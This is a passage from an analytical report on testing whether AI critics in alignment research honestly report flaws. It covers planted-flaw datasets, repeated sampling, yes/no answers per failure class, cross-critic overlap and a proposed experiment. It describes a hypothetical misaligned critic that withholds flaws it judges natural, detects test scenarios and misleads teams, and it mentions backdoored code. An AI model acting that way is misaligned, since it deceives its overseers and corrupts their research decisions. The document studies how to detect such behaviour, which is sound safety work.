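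A critic could score perfectly on such a test by objecting to everything. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, when they gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. A separate AI reviewer that could see only the finished document assessed the agents' drafts as they worked, and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The human authors also rejected both final papers, so the AI reviewer's verdict was correct. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that without a good paper in the test, nobody can tell whether the AI reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected anything.

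The team should therefore also show the critic the unaltered version of each proposal. It should check how prominently the critic reports each planted flaw, since a critic could mention the flaw but list it eighteenth out of twenty. The AI reviews in that study raised many of the same faults as the human experts, but presented the worst ones alongside minor complaints, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

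The test's most serious weakness is that a misaligned critic may report only flaws that look planted. Suppose it recognises 95% of planted flaws as planted and mistakes 5% of natural flaws for planted ones. If it reports 90% of the flaws it believes are planted and hides all others, the team would measure a reporting rate of about 86%, while the rate for natural flaws would be under 5%. This concern is realistic because the models in the UK institute's later sabotage tests could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked.

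### Collections of known flaws

The pairs of sound and flawed proposals in *Tampered ML* are probably the best available source of planted flaws for this purpose. To make each pair, Ebadian and colleagues had a language model extract the facts of an experiment from a published paper and write them up as a proposal. The model planned the flaw before editing the text, so that the change would affect the method and not the style. The median proposal has about 1,050 words, and the median edit changes 2% of the text, or roughly 21 words. Automated checkers discarded pairs in which odd phrasing revealed the altered version.

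The flaws belong to eight categories. About a fifth are confounded comparisons, where something else changes along with the factor under study, and 2.8% involve data leakage, where a method uses information that should be unavailable to it. A team could permit some categories, exclude others, and measure how the critic's reports change.

The collection is a limited test of honesty because a critic might realize that a proposal had been altered. The checkers looked for cues that would reveal the altered proposal to an ordinary reader, but a more capable critic might notice others. Some models justified a wrong choice by claiming to remember the source paper. A critic that really did remember it could compare the two versions and conclude that someone had planted the edit.

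The answer key is also least reliable for the hardest flaws. Human validators agreed that the planted flaw was real and consequential in 93% of the reviewed pairs that at least two of three leading models had solved, but in only 66% of those that all three had failed. A critic that doesn't report one of these harder flaws may have good reason to disagree with the key.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects correct and flawed solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Experts confirmed which solutions were correct and marked or described the errors in the others. This lets a team check whether a critic has found the actual error or has only guessed that something is wrong. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o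 recognised flawed solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 but was worse at identifying the error. The best model identified the first error in 69% of the flawed solutions.

The difference matters because a misaligned critic could object to B for a minor or mistaken reason and leave b1 out. This would still count as a success if the critic were scored by how many proposals it marks as flawed. People may also miss the substitution. One of the programming sets contains arguments that reach the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the error in 40% of these arguments, and the human baseline was 26%.

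*FindTheFlaws* also contains some natural errors. Those in the medical set are unintended mistakes by the model that wrote the solutions, whereas people or models planted many of the others. If a critic reports planted flaws much more often than natural ones of similar difficulty, it may be telling them apart. Matching the difficulty would be hard, though, and Recchia and colleagues warn that the errors in their collection may differ from those of a deceptive model.

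### Asking the same critic many times

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A critic that hides b1 might still mention it occasionally. If each independent answer has a 1% chance of mentioning b1, the chance that at least one of 300 answers does is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

This works for critics but not for the systems that write the proposals. Suppose an AI writes programs for difficult tasks and puts a backdoor, a hidden way in for an attacker, in 99% of them. The team can't benefit from the other 1% because it can't tell which programs those are. But if only 1% of a critic's answers explain a backdoor, and people can check the explanation, one such answer is enough to expose it.

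A perfectly consistent deceiver would never slip. Even if it were unsure whether a flaw was man-made, its best strategy would be to pick a cutoff probability and stay silent about every flaw on one side of it. Current language models are unlikely to be this consistent, and training penalizes a rare slip so little that larger models won't necessarily stop slipping. But nobody has measured how often a critic with a motive to hide a flaw would slip, and the number of answers the team needs depends on that rate. If the critic slips in 0.1% of its answers, the team needs about 3,000 answers for the same 95% chance of revealing the flaw, and 300 answers would give only a 26% chance.

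The first of the test's three conditions is that convincing false alarms are rare, because 300 answers also give a critic 300 chances to invent a flaw. The table assumes that half of all proposals have a flaw and that the critic reveals a real one in 1% of its answers.

| False alarms per answer about a sound proposal | Chance of at least one in 300 answers | Chance that a proposal with a convincing report is flawed |
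|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 79% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 97% |

If false alarms are as common as slips, a convincing report leaves the team where it started.

People also have to be able to check the explanations. They can run a program to see whether a backdoor opens, but they may never be able to settle a claim about what a future system would learn. Checking the 300 answers is a lot of work, although the team can group the many that will repeat the same few scenarios.

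Finally, the team has to read everything the critic writes, including drafts. If the critic can reread its answer before the team sees it and deletes 99% of its slips, the slip rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, and the team would need about 30,000 answers.

Some restrictions violate these conditions. If software enforces R1 by deleting every scenario that isn't about sensor tampering, it will also delete the rare answer that mentions b1. A fixed menu of 16 failures leaves no room for an explanation, so the team couldn't distinguish a slip from a random error. A team that combines a restriction with repeated sampling should therefore keep the unfiltered answers, even if it doesn't let them affect the choice of proposal.

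### Class-by-class answers

R3 requires the critic to answer "yes" or "no" for each listed class of failure, so a critic that hides b1 has to lie about it. When someone later discovers b1, the team can check the critic's answer against it.

R3 is useful as a test because it rules out some innocent explanations for a critic's failure to report a flaw. Suppose an honest critic would find b1 with probability 0.9, but would mention it only 60% of the time in reply to an open question, because it keeps its answers short. If the team began with a 10% suspicion that the critic was misaligned, its silence about b1 would raise this to about 22%. A false "no" under R3 would raise it to 53%, because an honest critic gives one only when it has missed the flaw. Two false answers would raise it to about 92% and three to 99%, assuming that an honest critic's misses are independent. The misses may not be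 independent, because an honest critic that understands training poorly could miss every flaw in that class.

Naming a class of failure may also help an honest critic find such failures, as it helped the models that Ebadian and colleagues tested. A team could name the class and ask the same question in many separate sessions, so a dishonest critic would have to lie in every one.

The list of classes needs a severity threshold. Under ARC's worst-case rule, almost every proposal has some admissible scenario in almost every class, so a truthful critic might answer "yes" for every class. Its answers would then not help distinguish good proposals from bad ones.

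A bigger problem is that the later check may come too late or not at all. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* notes that later research or the behaviour of real systems often reveals mistakes that an experiment missed. But researchers can't safely put a very advanced AI where it could do serious harm just to see whether it misbehaves.

People seem to need such checks to recognise a bad adviser. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI that had always been right or always wrong in earlier conversations. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the reliable AI 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, and showed no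 sign that they could tell the two apart.

There were only five conversations, each lasting at most five minutes, and the questions were mostly about physics, probability and logic. Alignment researchers who keep written records should do better. But a record of "no" answers is useful only if someone eventually learns which were false. Planted flaws can provide some feedback immediately, because the team already knows where they are.

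### Comparing separate critics

If one critic reports b1 and another doesn't, the team learns about the flaw and has a reason to question the critic that omitted it. The overlap between their reports can also help the team estimate how many flaws both missed. Suppose one critic reports 20 flaws, another reports 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first critic found two-thirds of the flaws the second reported. If they search independently, the first probably found about two-thirds of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 30. The team knows of 25, so about five remain.

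Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, but the calculation fails when the critics share blind spots or aims. If 14 of the flaws appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be about 21, which is how many the team would already know of. The team might conclude that almost nothing was missing, when both critics had left out the same flaws.

Shared training causes the same problem with withholding. Suppose each of two critics has a 10% chance of being misaligned, a misaligned critic always hides b1, and an honest one finds it 90% of the time. If the critics are independent, the chance that neither reports b1 is 3.6%. If shared training makes them either both misaligned or both honest, the chance is about 11%, and adding more critics trained the same way never brings it below 10%.

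Current AI reviewers' criticisms overlap a lot. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals with reviews by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They limited each AI review to five criticisms. Over 469 hours, 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms for correctness, significance and evidence. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from different AI reviewers of the same paper, about 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% for human reviewers.

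Part of the gap comes from the length of the reviews. The AI reviews contained 4.2 criticisms on average and the human reviews 8.8, and each match makes up a larger share of the possible pairs when both lists are short. After adjusting for this, each AI criticism had roughly 0.9 matches in another AI's review, and each human criticism had about 0.3 in another person's. The AI reviewers still repeated one another about three times as much, even though they came from three companies. Using critics from several developers doesn't seem to be enough to make them independent.

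A human reviewer adds more variety. All three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the points that human reviewers made. The human reviewers raised nothing similar to 26% of the AI criticisms, and the scientists judged 82% of those criticisms to be correct.

The study also shows how well honest critics can do under a limit on form. The scientists rated 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. But fewer of GPT-5.2's criticisms were factually correct (86%, compared with 92% for the human reviewer). The limit may have led the models to submit only their strongest points, but the study had no AI reviews written without the limit for comparison. The results also provide little evidence about which five criticisms a misaligned critic would choose, because none of the models had a known reason to mislead.

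The critics should work separately. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models (2026)* examines debates in which one AI proposes an answer, another criticises it, and a third judges. In 85% to 100% of the reviews that wrongly endorsed an answer, the critic had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem and checked the answer only against that. Critics that reached the right verdict had almost always worked through the problem themselves. One judge model also tended to skip its own checks when it could see opening statements from both sides. A second critic that reads the first critic's report might similarly adopt its view of B and never look for b1.

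### An experiment that would answer the question directly

None of these tests measures how a restriction changes the result of the research. An experiment could do so by giving some teams an honest critic, others a critic trained to mislead, and the rest no critic. Each kind of critic would be restricted for some teams and unrestricted for others. Every team would choose between two proposals, and those with a critic would then say whether they thought it was misleading.

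The experimenters would need to know which proposal is better. They could plant a repairable flaw in one copy of a published experiment and a fatal flaw in another, then describe both flaws to every critic so that honest and misleading critics had the same knowledge. Or they could use unpublished research, as Kirgis and colleagues did, where the researchers already know which approach worked and nobody can look up the answer.

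Producing a misleading critic may take some effort. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) showed eight language models a number between 0 and 1 and asked them to send a message about it. They told each model it would be rewarded if the receiver's estimate came out slightly too high. Theory predicts vague messages that reveal only a range. The models mostly reported the true number plus the overestimate they were rewarded for, which a receiver could easily subtract. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. A critic given only a bad incentive in its instructions might therefore be too easy to see through, and a restriction tested on it would look safer than it is.

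During training, the experimenters should reward the critic when a team adopts the worse proposal and penalise it for false statements. They should train it separately under each restriction, because a critic that learned to mislead with unlikely scenarios might fail when a likelihood threshold suddenly rules them out, even though it could have found a permitted substitute with practice.

Invented results for two restrictions, X and Y, show how to interpret the experiment.

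| Critic | Restriction | Teams that adopt the better proposal | Teams that call the critic misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60% | – |
| Honest | None | 90% | 10% |
| Misleading | None | 30% | 50% |
| Honest | X | 65% | 10% |
| Misleading | X | 30% | 15% |
| Honest | Y | 85% | 10% |
| Misleading | Y | 55% | 35% |

Restriction X hides the critic's influence, because the misleading critic does as much harm as before but teams now accuse it hardly more often than an honest one. Restriction Y reduces the critic's influence, because many more teams adopt the better proposal despite the misleading critic. Y also makes that critic harder to identify, so a team that expects to use the same critic for years might still hesitate to impose Y. Accusations against honest critics matter too, since a team that accused every critic would identify all the misleading ones.

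The experimenters would need about 160 decisions under each condition to detect a rise from 30% to 45% in the share of teams that adopt the better proposal. The scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues spent about four hours on each assessment of a paper's reviews. At that pace, one condition would take almost 700 hours of expert time. Language models could replace the teams at much lower cost, but different tricks might work on them. Each team should also receive its own critique, because people who read the same one may make the same mistakes.

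Recording each criticism's effect on the team, as well as the team's final choice, would help. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students decided separately whether to adopt each of eight AI suggestions, four sound and four flawed, for their written proposals, and one group had to justify every decision. The same method could show which scenario turned a team against the better proposal.

No published experiment seems to have compared honest and misleading critics with and without a restriction on the failures they may report. The nearest is in *The Critic Can Hurt* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studied automated searches for a good machine learning model. In each of eight rounds, a language model read the earlier results and chose which of 96 configurations to try next. Du and colleagues compared its choices with random ones and with those of an ideal adviser that always picked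 the best remaining configuration. On seven of eight datasets, a small language model from 2024 did worse than random choice. In the worst case, it lowered the final score from 0.93 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ideal adviser would have improved on random choice by less than 0.01 on every dataset.

Du and colleagues also corrupted a good adviser. Replacing its choices with random ones did almost no damage, even when they replaced every choice. Replacing them with deliberately bad ones did substantial damage once the share of bad choices passed a threshold, which was between 60% and 90% on most datasets. Consistent misdirection was therefore much worse than frequent random error, as we would expect from the steering argument.

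They then trained a detector to recognise harmful advice and switch to random choice when it found any. On six datasets, the detector scored 0.98 at telling harmful steps from harmless ones. But using it during the search gave results no better on average than a simple rule that switched to random choice whenever the last suggestion failed to improve the score. Good detection doesn't guarantee better results, so the direct experiment needs to measure both.

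The search also scored every configuration it tried and kept the best one, so bad advice could waste rounds but couldn't make it discard a good result. Most alignment research lacks this safeguard, so a team that drops proposal A because of a failure scenario has no such score to check that decision against.
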